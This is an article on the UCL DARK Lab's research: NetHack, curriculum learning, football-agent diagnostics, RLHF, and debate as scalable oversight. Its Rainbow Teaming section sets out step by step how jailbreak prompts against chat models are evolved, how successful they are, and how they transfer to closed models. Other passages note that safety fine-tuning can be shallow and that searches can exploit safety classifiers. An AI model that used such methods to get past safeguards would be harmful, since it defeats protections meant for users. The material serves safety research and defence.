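# The UCL DARK Lab: open-ended learning, language-model agents and robustness

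## 2018 to 2022: the lab's founding, NetHack and the automatic choice of training levels

The Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab was a machine-learning research group at University College London (UCL). The computer scientist Tim Rocktäschel led it until June 2026, when it merged into a larger British laboratory. It worked mainly on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. On its website, the lab described its subject as open-ended environments, which are, informally, worlds that keep producing situations that are new to an agent but that it can still learn from. These worlds rarely provide a reliable reward signal or a ready-made series of lessons, so the agent often has to create its own.

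In August 2018, Rocktäschel became a lecturer at UCL and a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in London, according to Rocktäschel's *Curriculum Vitae*. The first PhD student, Minqi Jiang, started in 2019, and three more, including Robert Kirk and Mikayel Samvelyan, started in 2020. Edward Grefenstette, who also worked at Facebook AI Research, was an honorary professor at UCL and co-wrote most of the early papers. Roberta Raileanu and Jack Parker-Holder later joined the faculty as honorary lecturers.

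So many people held double appointments that it is hard to separate the university group from the company. Jiang was on Facebook's own PhD programme. Facebook paid for some of the work outright, and its public code repository hosted much of the software. Several papers also had authors from Oxford, New York University or Berkeley, so "the lab's results" in these years is shorthand for joint results. In September 2021 Rocktäschel became manager of the reinforcement learning team at Facebook's London office, and in May 2022 he moved to Google DeepMind to lead a team on open-endedness, keeping his UCL post. The DeepMind job has since ended; the speaker biography in London Tech Week's *Tim Rocktaschel* describes it as a past role. The companies brought money, engineers and computing power, but the researchers still put a good deal of effort into keeping the early experiments cheap enough for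 a university to repeat.

### NetHack as a test

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy. Most agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward they will collect from then on. Researchers usually made progress by finding a game that existing agents could not play and working on it until agents could.

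Many of those games were the same every time, so an agent could rely on memorised actions. Agents had done badly for years at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and Go-Explore, the method that finally did well, worked partly by memorising sequences of actions that led back to places it had already reached. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) wanted a game where this kind of memorisation would be useless. Some existing games already generated a new world for every attempt, but they judged these either slow to run or too simple to remain a useful test for long.

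They chose NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987. The player goes down through more than 50 levels, retrieves the Amulet of Yendor, and then escapes through five very hard final levels, which players call ascending. Each game generates a new dungeon, so a player who dies has to start again in a different one. There are more than 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster. Winning runs can last hundreds of thousands of turns, and most people who win have spent a long time reading the fan-written wiki. But because the screen is only text, a computer can simulate the game very fast. Facebook AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) reports over 1.2 billion steps a day on two graphics processors.

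Küttler and colleagues left the game's rules unchanged and gave it a standard programming interface. They would consider the game solved when an agent achieved ten ascensions in a row, in unseen dungeons and with randomly assigned characters. (The longest human streak on the version they used was 61, though not necessarily with random characters.) They thought solving the game was out of reach for the foreseeable future and suggested comparing agents on the in-game score in the meantime, while noting that an expert can win with a deliberately low score.

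Their own agents, each trained for a billion steps, still played poorly, with average scores of 748 for a monk, 573 for a valkyrie, 314 for a wizard and 11 for a tourist, a character who starts out nearly helpless. The agents learned some surprising behaviours, such as kicking in locked doors, which reduces the player's health and can kill a player who kicks a wall by mistake. Agents trained on a small number of dungeons did well on those but poorly on new ones, and the gap was narrow only when they trained on at least 1,000 different dungeons. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), by Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, presented MiniHack, a kit for building small custom tasks out of NetHack's monsters, objects and rules.

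The NetHack Challenge, a public contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, pitted learned agents against hand-written bots. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score over 4,096 games. Hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural-network track. Even that entry, RAPH, was a hybrid that used a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing the inventory. Learned agents still improved almost fivefold on the 2020 baseline.

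No entrant came close to winning. The NetHack Challenge organisers reported no ascension in over half a million evaluation games. A score of 5,300 is only a little above what the NetHack community considers a beginner's score, while the average winning human run scores 6.98 million. Many entrants had found that the safest way to raise their median score was to stay near the top of the dungeon and kill weak monsters. This protects a weak character such as a tourist, but an agent that stays there never reaches the Amulet. The strategy also helps explain why so many of these agents starved.

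The organisers say the bots led because a programmer can write "find Minetown" or "pray when fainting from hunger" into the code, and can store everything the player has seen. A learning agent has to discover such routines from rare rewards. Both winning teams with hand-written bots said they had meant to enter the neural track but switched because their rules scaled better. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus at New York University trained networks to imitate AutoAscend, to test whether neural agents were too small or had seen too little play. With up to 100,000 recorded games, the imitators' average score levelled off at around 1,000, against roughly 8,500 for AutoAscend, and a network twice the size did worse. Adding reinforcement learning and labels for AutoAscend's internal strategies brought the best median to 972, against 4,918 for AutoAscend in the same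 evaluation. Each of these networks trained for 48 hours on one processor, so the result is weak evidence of what far larger models can do.

Researchers still use NetHack. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tests language-model agents on it and takes its main measure from the BALROG benchmark, which measures progress towards winning instead of the game's score.

### Choosing what to practise

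NetHack generates its dungeons at random. In any environment that generates levels, researchers must decide which ones the agent should train on next. A level is one particular configuration, such as one maze, and a simulator may be able to produce billions of them. The usual approach was to draw levels at random with equal probability. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) proposed returning more often to the levels where the agent still has the most to learn. The method requires only that the simulator can load a given level again, and needs no control over how levels are built.

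1. Before each episode, the algorithm decides at random whether to give the agent a new level or one it has already seen. With a fixed training set, replays become more likely as the agent works through the set.
2. The agent plays the level and learns from it in the ordinary way. At each step *t* the algorithm computes the prediction error δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). This is the reward just received, plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction made a moment earlier.
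3. The level's score is the average size of these errors over the episode, with errors from later steps folded in at a declining weight: S = (1/T) Σₜ |Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ|. The absolute value keeps pleasant and unpleasant surprises from cancelling out.
4. The algorithm ranks all seen levels by score and gives each the weight 1/rank. It raises the weights to the power 1/β, where β is a "temperature" setting, and scales them to sum to one.
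5. Scores go out of date, because the agent that earned them has since changed. The algorithm therefore mixes in a second distribution, which favours levels in proportion to the number of episodes since their last play. A setting ρ fixes its share.

Take three levels with β = 1. Their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 11/6, so by rank alone the algorithm replays them with probability 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. Suppose that the agent last played them 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago, and that ρ = 0.1:

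| Level | Weight by rank | Probability by rank | Episodes since last play | Probability by staleness | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.18 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The main experiments used a temperature of β = 0.1, which raises the weights to the tenth power and gives the top-ranked level about 99.9% of the rank-based probability. At that setting, nearly all the variety among replays comes from the staleness term and the constant reshuffling of the ranks.

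Prediction error can guide learning because it is largest on levels that the agent sometimes wins and sometimes loses. On a level far beyond its ability, the agent soon learns to expect failure, so its errors are small. Its errors are also small on a level it has mastered, because it expects success and gets it. Replaying the levels with large errors should therefore lead the agent through harder and harder levels without anyone having to define difficulty. In the maze experiments, the replayed levels did become harder as training went on.

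The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game, then played unseen ones. Prioritized replay raised the average test result by 28% over random sampling, and by 76% when combined with a technique that alters the images the agent sees. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The average return rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but stayed at 5.5 in Maze. Outside Procgen, in one family of mazes, an agent that chose among 6,000 levels did better on unseen mazes than one that drew freely from about 4 billion.

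### Regret, and what the theory guarantees

Prioritized replay worked, but its inventors had only an intuition about why. Related research at Berkeley provided a theory based on regret, which is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve on a level minus the expected reward of the agent's current policy. Regret has an advantage over difficulty as a guide to what to practise. A teacher that looks for levels where the agent does badly will soon settle on impossible ones, such as a maze whose exit is walled off. Choosing levels with high regret avoids this problem, because no policy gets any reward on an impossible level and so its regret is zero.

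The Berkeley method, PAIRED, trained a network to design levels on which a second agent beat the student agent by as much as possible. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that PAIRED and prioritized replay are special cases of the same game, in which a student plays against two teachers, a generator that makes levels and a curator that picks among existing ones. PAIRED uses only the generator, while prioritized replay generates levels at random and relies on the curator to choose among them.

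They prove a result about Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose the curator maximises regret and supplies a share *p* of the student's training, while random levels make up the rest. Then at equilibrium the student's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − *p*) of the lowest possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest rewards available. The bound is weak unless *p* is close to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, it equals 1, the entire range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing.

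That suggested changing the algorithm so that the student plays new random levels only to score them and does not learn from them. At equilibrium, a student that updates only on replayed levels has a minimax regret policy, meaning that its largest regret on any level is as small as any policy can make it. Although this discards training data, the altered method beat the original with half as many updates on 20 racetracks copied from Formula One circuits. In mazes, both versions of prioritized replay needed well under 250 million steps to surpass the results PAIRED reached after 3 billion.

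The guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show that training will ever reach an equilibrium. Maximising regret also requires the curator to know the best possible result on each level, so the team used two estimates of regret instead. "Positive value loss" averages only the errors in which things went better than the agent had predicted. "Maximum Monte Carlo" takes the highest reward the agent has so far achieved on the level and subtracts its current prediction.

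A curator is also limited to the levels its generator offers, and random generation may almost never produce the right level in a large space. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), addresses this by evolving levels. After the student has trained on a high-regret level, the algorithm makes a small edit to it, such as adding or removing a wall in a maze, and keeps the edited version if its estimated regret is high enough. A level that was just hard enough earlier in training can thus become the starting point for slightly harder ones, and complicated levels can grow from nearly empty ones. The researchers tested ACCEL on mazes and on a simulated two-legged robot walking over rough ground. The walking task had been the main demonstration of POET, an earlier evolutionary system that maintained a large population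 of agents alongside its terrains. ACCEL trains a single agent and runs on one desktop graphics processor. It keeps the earlier guarantee that if training reaches equilibrium, the student follows a minimax regret strategy.

Two further papers extended the idea. MAESTRO, which the lab listed among its ICLR 2023 papers, applies it to two-player games, where the curriculum must choose an opponent as well as a level. SAMPLR (2022) corrects a bias that any curriculum can introduce. An agent that practises mostly on unusual levels may misjudge how often chance events occur in the real task.

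### Do the scores measure regret?

The most damaging criticism of these methods came in *No Regrets* (2024), by Alexander Rutherford and colleagues, including Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the 2021 equilibrium proof. They found that the regret estimates used in practice track regret poorly. High scores correlated instead with the agent's success rate, so a good part of its training went on levels it had already mastered.

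An estimate of regret could be wrong. For example, if an agent has never solved a solvable maze that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, the true regret is 1. But the agent's best result so far is 0 and it expects 0, so Maximum Monte Carlo gives the maze a score of about zero, the same as for an impossible maze.

*No Regrets* proposes replacing regret with p(1 − p), where *p* is now the agent's success rate on the level. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Agents trained on high-scoring levels did better than those trained with the regret-based methods, both in mazes and in a robot-navigation task. Computing the score requires a clear definition of success and failure, and several attempts at each level to estimate *p*. The guarantee is also lost, because a solvable maze that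 the agent always fails has the highest regret but a score of zero.

This partly returns to the original idea. If an agent perfectly predicted its chance of success, p, at the start of an episode, its average error would be 2p(1 − p), which ranks levels in the same order. The 2020 intuition about levels at the edge of the agent's ability therefore holds up fairly well. The criticism does weaken the claim that the later algorithms maximised regret, which makes the equilibrium proofs less relevant to the agents people actually trained.

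Some later work has not followed the advice, and researchers seem to keep using prioritized replay without agreeing on what its scores should measure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted and gives the two older regret estimates as its typical scores. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) presents prediction error, used much as in the original method, as a simple and effective choice.

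In their 2022 position paper, *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette made a much broader claim for this line of work. Large neural networks had succeeded by learning from fixed collections of text and images, and exploration, the search for experience worth learning from, had been a topic only in reinforcement learning. They argued that every learning system needs exploration, because it will eventually learn all it can from any fixed collection. They thought the field had largely worked out how to train big models, and that choosing what data to learn from was becoming the bottleneck. The lab's own experimental evidence, however, came from mazes, racetracks and small video games, not from models trained on much of the internet.

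## 2023 to 2024: the turn to language models and Rainbow Teaming

In 2023 the lab's researchers turned to large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of documents. The researchers still looked for situations that a trained system handles badly. In the earlier work these were game levels, and the agent practised on them. With language models they were prompts, the text a user types in, and the researchers used them mainly to find faults in models that were already trained.

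### Quality-diversity search

An ordinary search for a system's weaknesses tends to find one and then return many small variations on it. Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods, keeps the best solution of each kind instead of one best solution overall. The lab built on a simple version called MAP-Elites, which stores solutions in a grid whose axes are features the researchers choose in advance. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, alters it, scores the result and determines which cell it belongs in. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or the solution already there scored lower. ACCEL's search had no such grid to keep its levels different from each other.

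Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, applied this to simulated football. Their method, MADRID, looks for starting positions from which a trained team makes mistakes. The team was TiZero, which had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and was then the strongest learned player of Google Research Football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts positions by which cell the ball is in. It keeps a separate grid for each of 51 reference players (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted bots). At each step it shifts the ball and the players at random, and keeps the new position if TiZero's estimated regret there is higher.

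MADRID estimates regret by comparing TiZero with the reference players. A match ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, and counts as 1 for a win, 0 for no goal and −1 for a loss. The estimate is the reference player's average result against TiZero, minus TiZero's average result against a copy of itself from the same position. If an early version of TiZero beats the final version from a position where the final version draws with itself, the estimate is 1 − 0 = 1. Unlike the "Maximum Monte Carlo" estimate from the maze work, MADRID's estimate can identify situations that the agent has never handled well, if a reference player does better there.

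From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference players. From around 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero, and the reference players scored about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle opponents who walked with the ball. These recurring mistakes are better evidence than the exact percentages, because each estimate came from only four repetitions of a game that involves a lot of chance, and a search that keeps the highest scores will keep some lucky ones.

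*Promptbreeder* (2023), by Fernando, Banarse and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Rocktäschel, had already applied evolution to language models. It had a model rewrite its own task instructions, as well as the instructions for how to rewrite them. With the evolved prompts, Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 83.9% of a set of school maths problems without worked examples, compared with 80.2% for a rival method of prompt optimisation.

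### Rainbow Teaming, step by step

Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, then test them by red teaming, which means looking for prompts that make them misbehave. Doing this by hand is slow, and earlier automatic methods often needed a person to specify each harmful request or kept producing similar attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) treated the task as a quality-diversity search. Most of the team worked at Meta, and others worked at UCL and Oxford.

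1. **The grid.** One axis has ten risk categories, such as fraud, and the other has ten attack styles, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. That makes 100 cells, with one prompt in each.
2. **Sampling.** The algorithm picks a stored prompt at random as the parent. It also picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
3. **Mutation.** A language model, the mutator, rewrites the parent to fit the new risk category and then rewrites it again to fit the new style. A filter throws out candidates that overlap too much with the parent, which removes about 24% of them.
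4. **Comparison.** The target model answers the new prompt. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew and picks the more harmful. It does so several times, with the order swapped, and the majority decides.
5. **Replacement.** If the new prompt wins, it takes the cell. Otherwise the old one stays.

A typical run repeated this loop 2,000 times. The mutator and the judge were both versions of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable parameters. Most runs took around two days on a cluster of data-centre graphics processors, so they used far more computing power than the lab's maze experiments.

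The researchers also used the method to find trivia questions that a small model gets wrong, with topic, question word and length as the axes. For example, the mutator might fill a cell for "what" questions about arts and entertainment with a question about the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The target, Llama 2-chat 7B, answered "USS Enterprise", while the larger 70B model answered "Pequod". If the judge finds that the question is factual and the larger model's answer is better, the algorithm stores the question with a score of 1. A question that fails can still go into an empty cell with a score of 0.1, because a later mutation may turn it into one that passes. The method filled 97% of the cells with an average score of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 when the mutator wrote every question from scratch.

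### Attack success, transfer and fine-tuning

The attack success rate is the share of prompts in the finished grid that draw an unsafe answer. With GPT-4 as the scorer, it was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for two other small open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. It was at least 90% for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat. These rates mean that at least nine in ten cells held a successful prompt after a long search, not that nine in ten hostile prompts succeed.

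The similarity filter made the prompts more varied but somewhat less successful. Removing it raised the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 99%, but also raised self-BLEU, a measure of how much the prompts' wording overlaps, from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, the search began to put nearly the same prompt in many cells.

Prompts found by attacking one model often worked on others. In the table below, a prompt counts as successful if Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged any of four answers to it.

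| Prompts found against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

Attacks that worked on safer models mostly worked on less safe ones too. An attacker could therefore use an open model to prepare attacks on a closed one such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. In these tests, such attacks succeeded up to 66% of the time.

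The researchers then used the prompts as training data. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 prompts, and had the 70B model write safe refusals to 1,200 of them. They fine-tuned the 7B model (trained it further) on these examples, and the success rate of the other 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's general ability hardly changed. Its score on school maths problems went from 22.4% to 21.9%, and on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 41.2% to 40.5%. Its helpfulness score from a reward model fell from 0.518 to 0.513. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

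The 300 test prompts came from the same kind of search as the training prompts, so a result close to zero is not very surprising. Running Rainbow Teaming again on the fine-tuned model was a harder test, and the search still found working attacks for 39% of the grid, down from 92% before fine-tuning.

During a Rainbow Teaming run, only the prompts evolve, while the target, the mutator and the judge stay the same. The researchers changed the target once, by fine-tuning it between two runs. They expected that alternating between attack and fine-tuning for several rounds would make the model more robust, but left this to future work. Such alternation would come closer than the published algorithm to the 2026 description by Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company Recursive, of Rainbow Teaming as two systems evolving against each other.

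### How much depends on the judge and the grid

Success rates depend on who scores the answers. Four of the researchers labelled 100 answers themselves and agreed with each other 83% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78%, so the automatic scorers look about as reliable as a person here. But when Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's numerical score, the search produced prompts that exploited the classifier, scoring higher with Llama Guard but lower with GPT-4. In a separate test on requests for help with cyberattacks, the automatic scorer counted every prompt as a success, while a human expert put the figure between 80% and 94%.

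The scores differed most on JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 specific harmful requests. Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of the 100 behaviours according to Llama Guard, but only seven according to the benchmark's own classifier. It still beat PAIR, an existing automatic attack, under both scorers, so its advantage over PAIR is more trustworthy than its exact success rate. Getting one particular harmful answer is also much harder than the 90% figures suggest.

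The grid also limits the method because the researchers picked the categories and wrote the mutation instructions for each attack style by hand, so a full grid provides no information about styles they left out. They list this as a limitation and suggest having the system discover its own categories. It also fits poorly with their description of the method as open-ended, since the search can produce new prompts indefinitely but only within the categories they chose.

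Some evidence suggests that the fine-tuned model also resists other attacks. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero, as scored by Llama Guard. But PAIR, like Rainbow Teaming, uses a language model to write readable prompts. The study didn't include token-level attacks, which add strings of odd characters or words to a request, so its results don't show whether the training helps against those.

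Llama 3-Instruct 8B, one of the models tested, was Meta's own. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), says that skilled attackers may still get harmful content out of the models and recommends adding a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, which reduced violations by 65% on average across its benchmarks. Filtering both prompts and answers in English cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused.

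A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps the quality-diversity approach and compares its method with the original on versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Ministral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The direct comparisons still rely on small models, far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

### What RLHF changes

Members of the lab were also studying what fine-tuning does to a model. Most chat models of the time went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Finally, the language model learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its supervised version:

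R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL

Here RM is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures the drift, and β sets the size of the penalty.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied which training stages help a model handle unfamiliar inputs. The team, from UCL, Meta and Oxford, trained versions of the 7B LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. They also gave existing instruction-following models harder requests with several steps. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

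RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Whether it generalised better is less clear, because a model can score higher everywhere and still drop just as much on unfamiliar inputs. In summarisation, scores for both methods fell by about the same amount between Reddit and news. RLHF generalised clearly better only on the multi-step instructions, which were the furthest from its training data. The comparison also favours RLHF somewhat, since an RLHF model starts as the supervised model and then gets extra training on human preferences.

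To measure diversity, the team drew 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 posts. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, although a measure of logical contradiction between them showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, which suggests that the model had settled into one style. Raising β lowered both quality and diversity, although in theory it should have restored some variety by keeping the model closer to its supervised version. The evidence that RLHF reduces diversity comes only from summarisation. The team found no meaningful differences in diversity among the instruction-following models, possibly because its measures suited short texts.

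Newer work suggests that the training data explain part of the gap in generalisation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks if the examples vary the wording of the instructions and include worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can generalise better than reinforcement learning, given a carefully mixed dataset and an equal budget of sampled answers. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for RLHF that halves each time the number of training examples quadruples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and does not settle whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is better.

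The loss of diversity looks at least partly fixable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports average diversity gains of 18% and 14% over standard RLHF for two small Llama models summarizing Reddit posts. RLHF may not be the only cause of the loss, since *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that the supervised and reward-based stages affect different kinds of diversity differently.

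### What stays underneath

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model fine-tuned to refuse loses the ability to do the harmful thing or only stops showing it. They used models small enough for them to examine the internal workings. The team came from Cambridge, UCL, Michigan, Harvard and NTT Research.

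They trained a small network to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could answer correctly by counting the *a*s and adding one. It seems to have done roughly this when it had seen few *b* questions before fine-tuning. With a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a*s and damaged its performance on *b*s. They call a shallow change like this a "wrapper" around the old ability. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the network more deeply.

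The researchers tested the same idea on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned six versions not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Within 30 training steps, the six versions put twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for a model whose original training data had no twists. That model caught up by 3,000 steps. The fine-tuning had not always worked well, since one version still put twists in 69% of its stories before the retraining.

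These are toy models, and plot twists are very different from dangerous knowledge. Still, the result suggests that a company could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose. It also raises doubt about whether the Rainbow Teaming defence, which used 1,200 refusals and a very low learning rate, would survive further fine-tuning. Samvelyan and colleagues report no test of this.

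Laura Ruis, a PhD student at UCL, looked at the original training data instead. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of simple maths questions. The influential documents for maths questions often showed how to do the calculation, for example in code. The sample was a small part of the training data, so the team may have missed rare documents that contained the answers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training on abstract procedural data also improved scores on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

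## 2024 to 2026: debate as a way to supervise stronger models

RLHF and Rainbow Teaming both need a judge, human or automatic, that can recognise a bad answer. Judging becomes harder as models produce work that their judges can't check, such as a long proof or a large program. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In 2024 members of the lab published a test of one proposed solution, debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one.

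### The 2018 proposal

The idea came from OpenAI, where Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to train a model by having two copies of it argue in short statements. A human then picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so they expected honest arguments to win.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear most of what the debaters could say about either place, but if both debaters are strong, the single line of argument they choose to pursue is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

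A mathematical example shows how much this could extend what a judge can check. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a million, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

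Irving and colleagues use complexity theory only as an analogy for debate. A judge who can quickly check a proposed solution can supervise problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can supervise all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

The prime-number debate works because Bob knows which half is wrong. In a long argument, a dishonest debater may be able to hide a mistake where the opponent can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for problems that meet a stability condition.

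The 2018 paper's one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six pixels was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Once trained, a model would answer questions without a debate.

### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debates between existing language models, without further training, help a judge who knows less than the models do. Akbir Khan of UCL led the project, with co-authors from Anthropic, Speechmatics, Redwood Research, FAR AI and MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Rocktäschel and Grefenstette advised.

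The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and covered science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). The team used only hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. The judge had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote it as evidence, and a tool marked a quote as verified if it matched the text exactly.

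Each debate had three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time. The team compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer while the judge questions it. Each consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Transcripts could not exceed 900 words, so each debater had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300. The team hired 30 human judges and kept 21 after a training phase. It chose the 21 by how well judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions, so that the selection did not depend on the correct answers.

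| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so consultancy barely helped the model judge. The figure for humans who read the story comes from QuALITY, and Khan and colleagues expect the true figure for their questions to be higher. Allowing human judges to ask the debaters questions made no difference. When a human judge chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotes. Judges also had a fair sense of when they were right. When the team excluded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%.

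### Why more persuasive debaters helped

The paper's title refers to a second experiment, in which the researchers made the models more persuasive. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. A model writes N versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which has not read the story either, picks the one most likely to convince a judge. The team used this and a method based on critiques to turn four language models into 20 debaters of different strengths, then ran a tournament between them.

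They rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of debates:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. The team also gave every debater two further ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong one. Suppose a model's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the right answer. If two copies of this model debate, the copy with the right answer should win 64% of the time, so the judge will be right 64% of the time.

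This gap between the two ratings was larger for more persuasive debaters, so when copies of the same model debated each other on a fresh set of questions, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. But judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

Some of that contrast comes from the design. A judge's accuracy in consultancy is the average of how often a consultant wins with the right answer and how often it loses with the wrong one. If a consultant wins 90% of the time when right and 60% when wrong, accuracy is (90 + 40)/2 = 65%. If it always wins, accuracy is 50%. In a debate, two equally persuasive copies of a model largely cancel each other out. Extra persuasiveness lowered accuracy in consultancy because it helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good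 at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones.

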